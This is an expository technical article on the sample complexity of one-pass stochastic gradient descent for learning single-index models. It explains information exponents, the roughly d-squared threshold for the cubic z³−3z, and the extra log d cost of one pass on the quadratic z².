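# How many steps SGD needs to find a hidden direction in high dimension

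## The problem: a hidden direction, a random start and a weak gradient

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard procedure for training neural networks. It starts from random weights, computes how the error on one training example changes with each weight, and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers that error. It then repeats this with the next example. Nobody can predict well how many steps SGD needs on a realistic task, so theorists have turned to target functions simple enough to analyze exactly. One of the most studied is the single-index model.

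A single-index model is a function of many input coordinates that depends on them only through one weighted sum. Write x for an input with d coordinates and u for a vector of length 1. The label of x is

y = f(u·x),

where u·x is the dot product and f, the *link function*, is an ordinary function of one variable. Moving x at right angles to u leaves the label unchanged, so one direction of the input space matters and the other d − 1 do not. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, cite statistical work on such models from the 1960s onwards. Machine-learning researchers took them up much later, as a test of whether a training procedure can discover for itself which small part of a high-dimensional input the labels depend on.

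An algorithm receives pairs (x, y) and has to find u. In high dimension, a random first guess is almost perpendicular to u, and each example then gives SGD only weak information about which way to move. The number of steps therefore grows with d, and how fast it grows depends on f in a way that is not obvious from its graph.

### The model and one step of SGD

In the standard version, the d coordinates of x are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. This distribution is the same in every direction, so information about u comes only from the relation between inputs and labels. It also makes z = u·x a standard Gaussian variable, whatever the direction u.

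The simplest predictor that can fit such labels is a single neuron f(w·x) whose weight vector w also has length 1. Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, give the algorithm the link function in advance, so it only has to find w. This makes the problem easier, but it isolates the search for the direction, which takes most of the steps. Larger networks also have to find the direction. If the first layer of a network is a linear map Wx, the network depends on x only through its inner products with the rows of W. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, base their lower bounds on this fact, because the fit stays poor while the rows of W have almost no overlap with u, whatever the deeper layers compute.

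The *alignment* α = w·u measures progress. It is the cosine of the angle between w and u, since both vectors have length 1. The neuron points in the hidden direction when α = 1 and is perpendicular to it when α = 0.

SGD also needs a loss, a number for how bad a prediction is. The most convenient one for analysis is the *correlation loss*, 1 − y·f(w·x), which falls as the product of label and prediction rises. Its gradient with respect to w is −y·f′(w·x)·x, so one step with learning rate η is

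w ← w + η·y·f′(w·x)·x, and then w ← w/‖w‖.

The division brings w back to length 1, and SGD with this rescaling is called *spherical SGD*. The update multiplies x by a single number, so each step adds a multiple of the current example to the weights. This also holds for other losses, and Barzilai and Shamir write the gradient at step t as a_t·x_t.

If the numbers a_t were constants, w would perform a random walk with no preferred direction, and its alignment with u would stay at chance level. Progress has to come from the dependence between a_t and x_t, which gives their product a small average component along u. The *population gradient*, the average of the gradient over the whole data distribution, is the signal in each noisy step.

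### Where a random start lies

If the first axis points along u, the first coordinate of a random unit vector w is α. The squares of the d coordinates of w add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same average, 1/d. So α has typical size 1/√d, which is 0.01 for d = 10,000 (an angle of about 89.4 degrees between w and u) and 0.001 for d = 1,000,000.

Drawing a new random start does not help much, because the chance that a random vector has an alignment above some fixed constant is exponentially small in d. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) recall this fact in *Online Stochastic Gradient Descent on Non-Convex Losses from High-Dimensional Inference*. They call the set of vectors perpendicular to u the equator, with u at the pole. Nearly all of the sphere lies close to the equator, in a region that Bruna and Hsu call the "mediocrity zone".

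Half of all random starts have a negative α. This makes no difference for an even link function, since u and −u produce the same labels. The sign can matter for other link functions, and the usual analyses assume that α starts positive.

### Hermite polynomials and the average loss

The component of the average gradient along u at α = 0.01 depends on f, and Hermite polynomials make the dependence exact. There is one for each degree, beginning with

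He_0(z) = 1, He_1(z) = z, He_2(z) = z² − 1, He_3(z) = z³ − 3z.

When z is a standard Gaussian variable, the product of two different Hermite polynomials averages to zero, and the square of He_k averages to k!. They do for Gaussian variables roughly what sines and cosines do for periodic signals: any f whose square has a finite average is a sum of them,

f(z) = Σ_j (c_j/j!)·He_j(z), where c_j is the average of f(z)·He_j(z).

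The property that matters here concerns two projections of the same input. If w and u have alignment α, then the average of He_j(w·x)·He_k(u·x) is

k!·α^k if j = k, and 0 otherwise.

The power of α comes from averaging over the part of the input that does not affect the label. We can write w·x = α·z + √(1 − α²)·t, where z = u·x and t is a standard Gaussian variable independent of z. The label does not depend on t. Averaging over t with z fixed gives α·z at degree 1. At degree 2, (w·x)² − 1 averages to α²z² + (1 − α²) − 1, which is α²(z² − 1). At degree 3, (w·x)³ − 3(w·x) averages to α³(z³ − 3z). In each case, He_k(w·x) averages to α^k·He_k(z). Multiplying by He_k(z) and averaging over z then gives the factor k!.

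Put the expansions of f(w·x) and f(u·x) into the average of the correlation loss, and all the cross terms vanish. With f scaled so that its square averages to 1, what is left is the formula of Damian and colleagues for the population loss:

L(w) = Σ_j (c_j²/j!)·(1 − α^j).

The loss depends on w only through α. No coefficient in the sum is negative, so when α is positive the loss falls steadily as α rises, with no local minimum before w reaches u. The same is true of the squared loss, for which Ben Arous and colleagues obtain twice this sum plus a constant for the noise in the labels.

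The formula assumes that the neuron's activation function is f. If it is a different function, the coefficient of α^j contains the product of the two functions' Hermite coefficients. Ben Arous and colleagues give the example of a linear neuron on labels z² − 1. The two functions share no Hermite degree, so the population loss is flat and SGD wanders over the sphere without ever finding u. If the leading product has the wrong sign, the equator becomes a minimum and SGD stays near it.

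### The information exponent

Differentiating the population loss, and keeping to directions along the sphere, gives the population gradient:

−(u − α·w)·Σ_j (c_j²/(j − 1)!)·α^(j−1), with the sum starting at j = 1.

The vector u − α·w is the part of u perpendicular to w, so a step against this gradient points in exactly the right direction, but the gradient's length is a problem. At α = 0.01, each power of α is a hundred times smaller than the one before, and the first non-zero term in the sum is larger than all the others combined.

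The degree of this first term is the *information exponent* k, the smallest j ≥ 1 for which c_j is not zero. The constant c_0 does not count, because it multiplies 1 − α^0 = 0. Near the equator, the population gradient has a length of about α^(k−1), up to a constant that depends on f. Ben Arous and colleagues, who introduced the information exponent, define it as the degree of the first non-zero term in the expansion of the population loss in powers of α around the equator. For Gaussian inputs the two definitions agree.

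We can find k for a given f using only a few averages. For a standard Gaussian z, z², z⁴ and z⁶ average to 1, 3 and 15, and every odd power averages to 0.

| Link function f(z) | c_1 | c_2 | c_3 | Information exponent k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU, max(0, z) | 1/2 | 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40 | 0 | 1 |
| z² | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| z³ | 3 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| z³ − 3z | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

ReLU, the most common activation function in neural networks, has c_1 = 1/2 because z·max(0, z) equals z² on half of the line and 0 on the other half. The cubic z³ equals He_3 + 3·He_1, and the linear term 3·He_1 gives it k = 1. Subtracting 3z leaves only He_3, which raises k to 3 and increases the number of samples that one pass of SGD needs from about d to about d².

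The table can also be read in terms of the shape of f. For a smooth f, integration by parts turns c_1 into the average slope of f, c_2 into its average curvature, and c_j into the average of its j-th derivative. A function with k = 1 therefore rises or falls on average. The function z² falls on the left as much as it rises on the right, so its average slope is zero, but it curves upwards everywhere. For z³ − 3z, both the slope, 3z² − 3, and the curvature, 6z, average to zero. Bruna and Hsu connect this with an old, simple estimator, the average of y·x over all examples. Its expected value is u times the average slope of f, which points along u for k = 1 and is zero for k ≥ 2.

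Random noise in the labels does not change k if it averages to zero at every z, because each c_j depends on y only through its average at each z.

### The signal against the noise

When d = 10,000, a typical start has α = 0.01. Ignoring constants, the signal α^(k−1) is 1 for k = 1, 0.01 for k = 2 and 0.0001 for k = 3.

The gradient on a single example is far longer than any of these. It is x multiplied by a number of order one, and the squared length of x is a sum of d squares that average 1 each, so the gradient has length about √d, which is 100 here. The noise is a hundred times the signal when k = 1, ten thousand times when k = 2 and a million times when k = 3.

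These ratios overstate the trouble somewhat. The noise is spread over all d directions, and along u its size is only of order 1. But the remaining part does harm indirectly. It makes w longer, and when the rescaling brings w back to length 1, the component along u shrinks with everything else. Damian and colleagues expand the update for small η and find that, on average, one step turns α into approximately

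α + η·(signal) − ½·η²·d·α.

The gain is proportional to η and the loss to η², so a small enough learning rate always leaves a net gain. With the numbers above, the learning rate must be below about 0.02 for k = 1, 0.0002 for k = 2 and 0.000002 for k = 3. A weak signal therefore slows SGD in two ways, because the gradient's component along u is tiny and the learning rate that multiplies it must be tiny too.

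Bruna and Hsu give a cruder estimate of how much data this requires. Averaging the gradient over n examples cuts the noise from √d to √(d/n). The signal at a random start is d^(−(k−1)/2), which exceeds the noise once n is well above d^k. For k = 3 and d = 10,000, that would be a trillion examples. The estimate is too high by a factor of about d because it requires the gradient to be accurate in every direction at once, whereas SGD only needs its alignment with u to grow over many inaccurate steps.

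### What counts as success, and what counts as cost

*Weak recovery* means reaching an alignment that stays above some fixed constant, say 0.1, as d grows. *Strong recovery* means reaching an alignment that tends to 1. The signal α^(k−1) is small only while α is small, so after weak recovery it stays above a constant, whatever k is. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that going from weak recovery to an alignment near 1 takes on the order of d samples for every information exponent. For k ≥ 2 this is a vanishing share of the total, so almost all of the data is used to reach weak recovery. In their simulations in 3,000 dimensions, SGD started at alignment 0.5 converged quickly on both z² and z³ − 3z with 1.5 million samples.

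We can count either the steps or the samples that SGD needs. *One-pass SGD*, also called online SGD, uses every example once. With a single example per step, the number of steps equals the number of samples. With batches of B examples, each step averages B gradients, so the number of samples is B times the number of steps. *Online Learning and Information Exponents* (Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues, 2024) shows how batch size affects both counts for k > 2. Up to a batch size of about d^(k/2), larger batches reduce the steps in proportion and leave the total number of samples at about d^(k−1). Beyond that size, under the squared loss, larger batches use more samples without reducing the steps. The squared prediction in that loss causes this limit. With the correlation loss, larger batches continue to reduce the steps up to a batch size of nearly d^(k−1).

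Computing time depends more on the number of samples than on the number of steps. One gradient for one neuron takes on the order of d multiplications, so the total work is about d times the number of gradients, regardless of batch size. Large batches help mainly because a machine can process them in parallel. An algorithm that goes over the same examples repeatedly takes more steps than it has samples, and k may then no longer determine how many samples it needs. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) discusses this case.

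### How much data the problem itself requires

The data contain enough information to find u, so a lack of information does not explain SGD's difficulty. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) shows that about d/ε² samples suffice, up to logarithmic factors, to find a direction whose squared alignment with u is at least 1 − ε². For a fixed accuracy, this is of order d for both z and z³ − 3z.

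The method behind this bound is exhaustive search. It covers the sphere with a fine net of candidate directions, so that some candidate lies close to u, then scores every candidate on the data and keeps the best. The number of candidates grows exponentially with d, but the chance that a given wrong candidate outscores the right one shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. A number of examples proportional to d is therefore enough to rule out all the wrong candidates. Scoring exponentially many candidates is computationally infeasible at d = 10,000, so the method serves only as a baseline for how many examples are needed.

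For certain link functions, there is good evidence that every practical algorithm needs more samples than this baseline, but this is not true of polynomials such as z³ − 3z. Bruna and Hsu describe an efficient algorithm by Chen and Meka that recovers the direction from noise-free labels with a number of samples linear in d, up to logarithmic factors. One-pass SGD needs about d² samples for the same function, roughly d times more than the task requires, and the excess is due to the algorithm.

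## The cubic target z³ − 3z: about d² samples in one pass

Ben Arous and colleagues proved two theorems about one-pass spherical SGD, one giving a number of samples with which it succeeds and the other a number with which it fails. For z³ − 3z, both numbers are d² up to a logarithmic factor. At d = 10,000, d² is a hundred million samples.

### The algorithm and what the theorems assume

The algorithm is one-pass spherical SGD from a random start, except that before each step it drops the part of the gradient that points along w. This makes little difference, because that part would only change the length of w, which the rescaling restores. The paper writes the learning rate as η = δ/d and calls δ the step size. Much of the analysis is about how small δ has to be.

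The theorems rest on two assumptions. One is that the population loss strictly decreases as the alignment α rises from 0 to 1, so an idealized learner that follows the population gradient reaches u from any start with positive alignment.

This assumption can fail when the neuron's activation function differs from the link function. Suppose the labels mix He_2 and He_4, and the activation uses the same two polynomials but flips the sign of He_4. For one choice of coefficients, the population loss is α⁴ − α² plus a constant, which has its minimum at α = 1/√2, so SGD settles about 45 degrees from u. Nobody can test the assumption on data, because it concerns the unknown distribution that generates the data.

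The other assumption limits the noise, which is the difference between the gradient on one example and the population gradient. The variance of its component along u must not grow with d. Its length must be of order √d, with slightly more than four moments bounded on that scale, which rules out rare but enormous gradients. Both assumptions hold for Gaussian inputs if the activation matches the link function, the slope of f grows no faster than a polynomial, and the label noise has slightly more than four finite moments. The cubic meets the slope condition because its slope is 3z² − 3.

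Neither assumption requires the loss on individual examples to be convex, and near a random start it typically is not. Many earlier convergence results for SGD also required bounds on the derivatives of the loss that do not grow with d. Ben Arous and colleagues point out that even linear regression with Gaussian inputs violates this requirement.

### The thresholds

Let n be the number of samples, which is also the number of steps. The theorems describe the limit of large d. In the table, "far below" means that the ratio of the two quantities tends to zero, and "far above" means that it tends to infinity.

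| Information exponent | Example | SGD fails if n is far below | SGD succeeds if n is far above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z | d | d |
| 2 | z² | d·log d | d·(log d)² |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | d² | d²·(log d)² |
| any k ≥ 3 | He_k | d^(k−1) | d^(k−1)·(log d)² |

Success means strong recovery, where the alignment at the end of the run tends to 1, given a suitable step size and a positive starting alignment. Failure means that the largest alignment SGD reaches during the run tends to 0, so it does not achieve even weak recovery. For d = 10,000, the thresholds in the "fails" column are 10,000 samples for z, about 92,000 for z², 100 million for the cubic and a trillion for He_4.

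The two columns differ by logarithmic factors for k ≥ 2. *Online SGD on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, in its 2021 journal version, describes the thresholds as optimal up to (log d)² and says the lower values are expected to be the true ones. For k ≥ 3, the extra logarithms come from the success proof, which uses a step size smaller by a factor of log d so that an occasional large gradient cannot disrupt the growth of α.

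*From Information to Generative Exponent*, a later paper, analyzes the same algorithm under the correlation loss, with polynomial activations that may differ from the link function. It shows that when the learning rate η is at most about d^(−k/2), d^((k−2)/2)/η steps are necessary and sufficient for weak recovery, up to logarithms. For the cubic this is √d/η, so a learning rate ten times smaller requires ten times as many samples.

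The theorems also apply outside regression, to problems in which the average loss depends only on the alignment with one unknown direction. Finding the main axis of variation in a stream of data has k = 2. Fitting two Gaussian clusters centred at opposite points has k = 1 if the clusters differ in size and k = 2 if they are equally large. Tensor PCA means recovering a vector from noisy copies of the array of all products of p of its coordinates. It has k = p, so p = 3 gives the same d² threshold as the cubic.

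More recent work has found the exponent k − 1 in other settings. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) studies networks that learn to remove noise from data. There are no labels, and the hidden direction is in the distribution of the inputs. One-pass SGD needs roughly d^(k−1) samples to find it, and that many are enough, where k is computed from both the loss and the data distribution. In *The Multiscale Single-Index Model* (2026), SGD has to find K hidden directions together, and K takes the place of k. For K above 2, a constant multiple of d^(K−1) steps is enough for weak recovery from a favourable start, with no logarithmic factor.

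### Drift, noise and the largest safe step

A short calculation gives the threshold d^(k−1). Suppose that SGD followed the population gradient exactly. Near the equator each step would raise the alignment by about

(δ/d)·α^(k−1),

up to a constant that depends on f. This is the *drift*. From a starting alignment α₀, the drift alone brings α up to a constant after about

- d/δ steps for k = 1,
- (d/δ)·log(1/α₀) steps for k = 2,
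- (d/δ)·α₀^(−(k−2)) steps for k ≥ 3.

At a random start, α₀ is about 1/√d, so the last line becomes d^(k/2)/δ, or d^(3/2)/δ for the cubic. If δ could be 1, a million samples would be enough at d = 10,000.

Noise prevents this. The gradient on a single example has a random component of order one along u, so each step also changes α by a random amount of order δ/d. The current weights depend only on earlier examples, and the new example is independent of them. The random change therefore averages to zero whatever happened before, and over T steps the changes largely cancel. Their sum has a typical size of

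δ√T/d.

A sum of this kind is called a martingale, and Doob's inequality bounds its largest value over the whole run as well as its final value.

The sum must stay below the starting alignment. The drift is proportional to α^(k−1), so if noise wipes out the little alignment that SGD has at the start, the drift has almost nothing to build on. Requiring δ√T/d to be at most 1/√d gives

δ ≤ √(d/T).

The drift requires T ≥ d^(k/2)/δ. With the largest permitted δ, this becomes T ≥ d^((k−1)/2)·√T, so T ≥ d^(k−1). At this threshold, δ = d^(−(k−2)/2) and the learning rate is η = δ/d = d^(−k/2).

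For the cubic with d = 10,000, the step size is δ = 0.01 and the learning rate is one millionth. In the first step, the drift is about 10⁻¹⁰ and the noise is about 10⁻⁶, ten thousand times larger. Over the first hundred million steps, the drift at its initial rate adds up to 0.01, the size of the starting alignment. The noise also adds up to 0.01, because it grows only with the square root of the number of steps. With far fewer steps, the drift at this learning rate would not make a difference.

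Rescaling w to length 1 gives the same limit on the step size. Each gradient has length √d and is almost entirely at right angles to u. Successive gradients point in unrelated directions, so after T steps the noise has moved w a distance of about η√(dT). Once that distance reaches 1, w is at an essentially random point on the sphere and has lost its initial alignment. Keeping the alignment therefore requires η√(dT) ≤ 1, which is equivalent to δ ≤ √(d/T).

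When n is above the threshold d^(k−1), a range of step sizes works. For n = 100·d^(k−1), the range runs from a hundredth to a tenth of d^(−(k−2)/2), again ignoring constants and logarithms. The drift is too slow if the step is smaller, and the noise overwhelms the drift if it is larger. The range shrinks to a single value at n = d^(k−1).

Ben Arous and colleagues make the calculation rigorous by showing that, with high probability, the alignment stays above a curve that starts at α₀/2 and grows with a fixed fraction of the ideal drift. They then solve for the time when this curve reaches a constant. The argument works whenever α₀ ≥ γ/√d, where γ can be any fixed positive number, so it covers almost all random starts on the positive side.

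### A better start, and a second derivation

Damian and colleagues reach the same threshold by a different route, which also shows how much a better start is worth. They start from the average change in α per step given earlier,

η·α^(k−1) − ½·η²·d·α,

and suppose that the learner could choose the best η at every moment. The expression is largest at η = α^(k−2)/d, where the gain per step is α^(2k−3)/(2d). This gain is the squared signal divided by the squared length of the gradient, a signal-to-noise ratio, and then divided by 2α. Treating the number of steps t as continuous and dropping the factor ½ gives the differential equation

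α' = α^(2k−3)/d.

For k ≥ 3 its solution, started at α₀, reaches a constant after about

d·α₀^(−2(k−2))

steps. The paper prints the exponent as −2(k − 1), but this is a slip. With α₀ = 1/√d the printed exponent would give d^k, while −2(k − 2) gives the d^(k−1) that the authors go on to state. The same equation covers the other two cases. For k = 1 it reads α' = 1/(d·α), and the solution takes on the order of d steps. For k = 2 it reads α' = α/d, which describes exponential growth and takes about d·log(1/α₀) steps. This is a heuristic derivation, since it follows only the average change in α and leaves the noise along u to the full proof.

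For the cubic the count is d/α₀², so doubling the starting alignment cuts the number of samples to a quarter. For k = 4 it cuts it to a sixteenth. With d = 10,000, and without constants, the formula gives:

| Starting alignment α₀ | Samples for k = 3 | Samples for k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (random start) | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| 0.02 | 25 million | 63 billion |
| 0.1 | 1 million | 100 million |
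| 0.5 | 40,000 | 160,000 |

One of the two powers of α₀ in this saving comes from taking longer steps. For a start at α₀ = d^(−ζ) and a fixed step size, Ben Arous and colleagues find that the drift takes d^(1+(k−2)ζ)/δ steps. For the cubic, doubling α₀ at a fixed δ therefore only halves the time. The other factor of two comes from doubling the step size, which the better-aligned start allows.

The ideal learning rate α^(k−2)/d also rises during training. For the cubic at d = 10,000, it goes from one millionth at the start to about one ten-thousandth near the end. In practice α is unknown, so SGD can't follow this schedule exactly, but doing so would save only a constant factor in the search. A constant learning rate gives the right power of d because most of the time is spent at the beginning of the run, when the rate has to be small anyway.

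The theorems assume a positive starting alignment, and this matters for the cubic. The drift is proportional to α² and positive on both sides of the equator, so it pushes a negative alignment up towards zero but fades as the alignment gets there. Only noise can then carry w across. Ben Arous and colleagues expect similar results for all starts if the noise along u is guaranteed not to be too small, but they do not prove it. Without such a guarantee, a run that starts exactly on the equator could stay there forever.

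### The search takes nearly all the samples

Ben Arous and colleagues divide a run into a *search phase*, which lasts until weak recovery, and a *descent phase*, which takes the alignment from there to nearly 1. The drift makes the search phase much longer. For the cubic with d = 10,000 and a constant learning rate of one millionth, the drift alone takes about 50 million steps to raise α from 0.01 to 0.02. The next doubling takes 25 million, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The alignment reaches 0.5 after about 98 million steps and needs only about 2 million more to reach 0.9. For larger k, the first doubling takes an even larger share of the search, three quarters when k = 4 and seven eighths when k = 5.

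The descent phase takes on the order of d samples only if its step size δ is of order one, because a single step can raise the average alignment by at most about δ/d. With the small step size from the search, the descent takes about d/δ steps, which is d^(3/2) for the cubic. That is the 2 million steps in the example, and raising the learning rate a hundredfold after the search would cut them to about 20,000. Even with the small step size, the descent's share of the samples shrinks to zero as d grows.

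In the descent phase the noise averages out, and the alignment follows the noise-free curve of the population gradient more closely as d grows. In the search phase the accumulated noise is as large as the alignment, so individual runs don't follow such a curve. A run whose alignment happens to rise from 0.01 to 0.02 early on saves about half of its total time, and a run that slips back loses a similar amount. The theorems therefore give the order of magnitude of the search time, but its exact length is random.

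### Simulations in 3,000 dimensions

Ben Arous and colleagues ran the algorithm with d = 3,000 on z² and on z³ − 3z, four times each from random starts. They used 300,000 samples for z² and 90 million for the cubic, roughly ten times the respective thresholds of d·log d (about 24,000) and d² (9 million). In both cases the algorithm used almost all of the data to reach a noticeable alignment. The runs differed widely in the search phase and did not follow the noise-free curve.

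By contrast, the runs that started at alignment 0.5 stayed close to that curve. They used 1.5 million samples, a sixtieth of the number budgeted for the cubic from a random start.

Another experiment compared z³, z² and z³ − 3z on the same inputs and the same hidden direction, with up to 90 million samples per run. SGD took far longer to find the direction for z³ − 3z than for z³, although the two functions differ only by a linear term.

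Simulations at a single value of d show that the gap between search and descent, which the theorems describe for d tending to infinity, is already large at a few thousand dimensions. They cannot confirm the exponent, because it describes how the number of samples grows with d.

### What the lower bound rules out

The proof that fewer samples fail uses the same ingredients to bound the alignment α from above. Rescaling can only shrink a positive alignment, so the bound can ignore it. The accumulated noise stays within a small multiple of 1/√d. The alignment therefore stays below a curve that starts slightly above the true starting alignment and grows at the full rate of the drift. This curve needs about d^(k/2)/δ steps to reach a constant. If δ is at most √(d/n), this time is at least n·√(d^(k−1)/n), which is much longer than the run of n steps when n is far below d^(k−1). If the alignment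 drops below zero, the argument restarts when it next becomes positive.

The result applies to SGD that sees each example only once. When SGD sees an example again, the weights already contain a multiple of it, so the noise is no longer independent of the weights and may not average to zero. On the same target, smoothing the loss can reduce the number of samples needed to about d^(3/2), and using each sample twice can reduce it to about d.

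The bound also limits the step size to about √(d/n) for k ≥ 3. If δ is only required to stay bounded, the same argument rules out success below about d^(k/2) samples, which is d^(3/2) for the cubic. The paper's discussion of its examples gives a lower bound of order d^(3/2)·log d samples for the cubic to leave the search phase. This conflicts with the paper's own theorem, which requires d² samples for the step sizes it covers, and the theorem is the one to follow. At d = 3,000, the two figures are 1.3 million and 9 million samples.

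Barzilai and Shamir object that such small steps make SGD behave almost like gradient flow, its continuous-time counterpart, whereas SGD in practice often behaves quite differently. They also note that spherical SGD can fail to reproduce the dynamics of ordinary SGD, which lets the length of the weights change. Their lower bound of about d^(k−1) samples doesn't restrict the weights to a sphere and allows much larger steps, but it requires a bounded target, and z³ − 3z is unbounded.

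## The quadratic target z²: the logarithm that one pass costs

One-pass SGD needs about d·log d samples to learn z², while the problem requires only on the order of d. SGD can avoid the extra log d factor by going over the same data many times, provided that a few very large labels do not dominate the gradient.

Learning z² is a version of *phase retrieval*, the problem of recovering a signal from the squared magnitudes of linear measurements. For example, a detector that records the intensity of a light wave loses its phase. Mondelli and Montanari (2017), in *Fundamental Limits of Weak Recovery with Applications to Phase Retrieval*, list X-ray crystallography, microscopy, astronomy and quantum mechanics among the applications. The signal in these applications is often a complex vector. Here it is the real vector u, the measurements are the labels y = (u·x)², and only the sign of u·x is lost.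 No algorithm can tell u from −u, so success means recovering u up to its sign.

### Every doubling takes equally long

The average correlation loss for z² is a constant minus a multiple of α². It is flat at the equator and curves downwards towards both u and −u. If the length of w can vary and the loss is the squared loss, the equator also contains a true saddle, where the loss rises when w becomes longer or shorter and falls when w turns towards u.

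A random start lies very close to this flat place, but the slope grows in proportion to the distance from it. With learning rate η = δ/d, the drift multiplies the alignment by about 1 + δ/d at each step, ignoring constants. For δ = 1 and d = 10,000, the alignment doubles every 6,900 steps, whatever its current value. Going from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 39,000 steps, or 3.9 per dimension. For d = 1,000,000, the climb starts at 0.001 and takes 6.2 steps per dimension. The alignment has to grow by a factor of about √d, and because it grows exponentially, the number of steps per dimension is proportional to log d. For the cubic target, the first doubling takes half of the search.

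Noise also does less harm than it does for the cubic. Over the first d steps it adds up to about δ/√d, the same order as the starting alignment. After that the alignment has grown, so new noise of the same size matters less and less. The success theorem of Ben Arous and colleagues does not use this and keeps the limit δ ≤ √(d/n) from the cubic case. Since the drift needs n ≥ d·log d/δ, this gives n ≥ d·(log d)². Tan and Vershynin removed the extra logarithm for the closely related link function |z|, proving that on the order of d·log d samples are enough from any start, even one exactly on the equator.

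### Which step sizes the lower bound covers

For k = 2, the failure theorem of Ben Arous and colleagues holds for every step size δ that stays bounded as d grows, which means learning rates up to a constant times 1/d. In n steps, the drift can multiply the alignment by at most about exp(C·δ·n/d), where C is a constant, and this factor must reach √d for SGD to find the direction.

Could a larger learning rate climb faster? The average change per step from the first section suggests not. For k = 2 it is approximately

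(δ − δ²/2)·α/d,

where the negative term comes from the rescaling. The gain is largest at δ = 1 and turns into a loss above δ = 2. Even at the best δ the alignment grows only like exp(n/(2d)), which reaches √d at n = d·log d.

This calculation tracks only the average, so it is not a proof. Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, describe 1/d as the largest stable learning rate and note that it would be hard to prove a lower bound for all batch sizes and step-size schedules. Barzilai and Shamir allow learning rates up to about 1/√d, but for k = 2 their bound is of order d only up to logarithmic factors, so it cannot show the extra log d. They also require a bounded target, which excludes z².

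### Why relabelling does not help

*Relabeling*, which means applying some function T to every label before training, makes certain targets easier by lowering their information exponent. Two gradient steps on the same batch have a similar effect, but neither method can lower the exponent for z².

Relabelling y as T(y) gives k = 1 only if the average of T(y)·z is non-zero. For y = z², this average is zero for every T, because T(y) is the same for z and −z and their contributions cancel. The same is true of every even link function. Relabelling therefore leaves the exponent at 2 or raises it, and the alignment still has to grow exponentially from 1/√d. Kovačević and colleagues point out that earlier work on reusing data covered only the relabelling effect of two passes, which one-pass SGD can reproduce by changing its loss. If reusing data helps with z², it must do so by some means other than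 relabelling.

### Full-batch descent fails on the plain quadratic

*Full-batch* gradient descent averages the gradient over the same full set of n examples at every step. Kovačević and colleagues first study it in the setting of Ben Arous and colleagues, with the correlation loss and weights of length 1. They let the step size tend to zero, so that descent becomes gradient flow.

For z², the gradient on the full dataset is −A·w, where

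A = (2/n)·Σ y_i·x_i·x_iᵀ.

This d × d matrix does not depend on w. The flow repeatedly multiplies w by A and rescales it, which is called *power iteration*, and converges to the eigenvector of A with the largest eigenvalue. With unlimited data, A has eigenvalue 6 along u and 2 in every other direction, so that eigenvector is u.

With limited data, a few examples can dominate A. The labels are squares of Gaussian variables, and the largest of n such squares is about 2·log n. Take d = 10,000 and n = 50,000. The largest label is then around 20, and the squared length of its input is about 10,000, so this one example adds

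2·20·10,000/50,000 = 8

to A in the direction of its own input. Together with the background of 2, that direction gets about 10, more than the 6 along u. The flow therefore ends near an input that happened to have a large label, and the alignment of that input with u is only about 0.045. More data dilutes the outlier, but its contribution of roughly 4·d·log n/n drops below 4 only when n exceeds about d·log n.

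Kovačević and colleagues prove that if n is far below d·log d, the alignment at the end of the flow tends to zero. For this target, reusing the data brings no gain over one pass. In their simulations, with learning rate 0.1 and 1,000·(log d)² steps, the number of samples per dimension needed to reach a given alignment grew in proportion to log d, consistent with the proof.

The failure depends on both the loss and the target. For the squared loss on z², Kovačević and colleagues cite evidence that parts of the loss landscape are already favourable when n is a fixed multiple of d.

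### Truncating the quadratic removes the logarithm

To limit the large labels, Kovačević and colleagues replace z² in both the link function and the neuron's activation with a function that equals z² for |z| up to √M and then levels off smoothly to a constant. This bounds the labels, so each example adds at most a constant times d/n to the matrix. This contribution is small when the fixed ratio n/d is large enough.

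They prove that if n ≥ C·M⁴·d, full-batch flow from a random start ends, with high probability, at an alignment of at least

1 − C·(e^(−M/2) + (d/n)^(1/5)).

In the proof, the matrix now changes with w because the neuron is truncated too. The change is uniformly small, since for any w only a small fraction of examples falls in the truncated range. The two largest eigenvalues therefore stay near 6 and 2, and the leading eigenvector stays close to u. The loss falls along the flow until w reaches a stationary point, which must be an eigenvector of the matrix at that point. Stationary points at non-leading eigenvectors are unstable, and a random start has probability zero of ending at one of them.

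The truncated function is still even and has k = 2, so the d·log d lower bound for one-pass SGD still applies. Full-batch flow therefore needs fewer samples than one-pass SGD on the same target and loss, by a factor that grows like log d. Truncating the labels is itself a relabelling, but it leaves the exponent unchanged and helps only because it stops large labels from dominating the matrix that full-batch flow uses repeatedly.

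The guarantee applies only to very large d. At d = 10,000, log d is 9.2, while M⁴ is 4,096 for the M = 8 used in the simulations. A refined argument lowers M⁴ to M^2.01, which is about 65, but log d exceeds 65 only when d is above 10²⁸. For realistic dimensions, the evidence comes from the simulations, where the curves of alignment against n/d for different d nearly coincided except at small n/d.

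### The logarithm moves from samples to steps

The proof for the truncated flow does not bound how long the flow takes. It controls the matrix only up to an error about √d times larger than the starting alignment, which is too large to follow the early growth. It also leaves a gap to perfect alignment at any fixed n/d.

Kovačević and colleagues close both gaps for full-batch gradient descent on the squared loss, with the target min(z², M) and weights whose length can change. The weights start in a random direction with length d^(−15). For n ≥ C·M⁴·d and a small constant learning rate η, the search takes at most on the order of (log d)/η steps. After that, a bound on the squared distance to u or −u shrinks by a constant factor at every step, so the algorithm achieves strong recovery at a fixed ratio n/d. The labels contain no noise, and the neuron has the same truncated form as the target.

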